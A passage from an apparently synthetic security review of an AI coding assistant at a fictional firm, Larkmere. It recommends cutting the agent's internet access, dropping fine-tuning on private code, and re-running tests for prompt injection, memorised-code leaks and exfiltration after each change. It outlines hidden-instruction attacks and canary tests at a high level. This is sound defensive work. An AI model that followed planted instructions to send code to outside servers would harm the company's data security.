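| Agent without internet access | Direct transfers to outside servers | Memorised code, wiki leaks and harmful code changes | Internal copies of packages and documentation, and manual work on the public libraries |

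Removing fine-tuning also makes the canary tests unnecessary. How much quality drops without it depends on the code and the model, so Larkmere should measure the difference. The company could give both the fine-tuned model and the unmodified one 50 bugs that its engineers have already fixed, with the same access to files. If the unmodified model does nearly as well, Larkmere has little reason to keep private code in the weights.

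Separate models are practical for Larkmere because it has only two access groups. It could train one model on the 340 open repositories for all 60 engineers, and another on all 400 for the payments team only. With LoRA, both could share one base model. But a consultancy with a separate group for each of 30 clients would have to train and test 30 models.

Cutting the agent off from the internet would close the gap left by having GitHub on the list of approved addresses. The agent would have no way to send data out, which is one of the three conditions for theft by hidden instructions. An engineer would have to copy the agent's changes to the three public libraries by hand, which is little work at Larkmere but would be a lot for a company whose code is mostly public.

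The author would cut off internet access first, because this works even against attacks nobody has thought to test. Larkmere should then stop fine-tuning unless the comparison on old bugs shows a clear benefit. If it does, training only on the 340 open repositories is simpler than running two models, and the payments team can still give the assistant the team's own files as context.

### When to repeat the review

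OWASP advises testers to run their tests at least before deployment and regularly afterwards, with new attacks as methods improve. Repeating everything after every change would take too long, so the author would match the tests to the change:

- **A new base model or fine-tuning run** calls for the origin check, the canary test and the hidden instruction. Results from the old model do not carry over.
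- **A change to the server, proxy or network** calls for another attempt to reach the server from outside.
- **A new source in the index, or a repository that becomes restricted,** calls for the low-access test. The reviewer should also check whether the current model learned from that repository.
- **A new tool or more freedom for the agent** calls for the hidden instruction and the inspection of commits.
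- **A leak, or a published attack on any part of the system,** calls for the relevant test at once.

Giving the agent more freedom may require no new software, so the change is easy to overlook. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from 0 for autocompletion to 5 for an agent that starts its own tasks. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a developer supervises. At level 4, it works without approval for each step, and a person sees only the result, such as a pull request. The same agent can work at either level, so Larkmere could switch between them by changing a single setting.

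Small changes can also go unrecorded, so the author would repeat the whole review every six months, starting with a new list of what the system holds.
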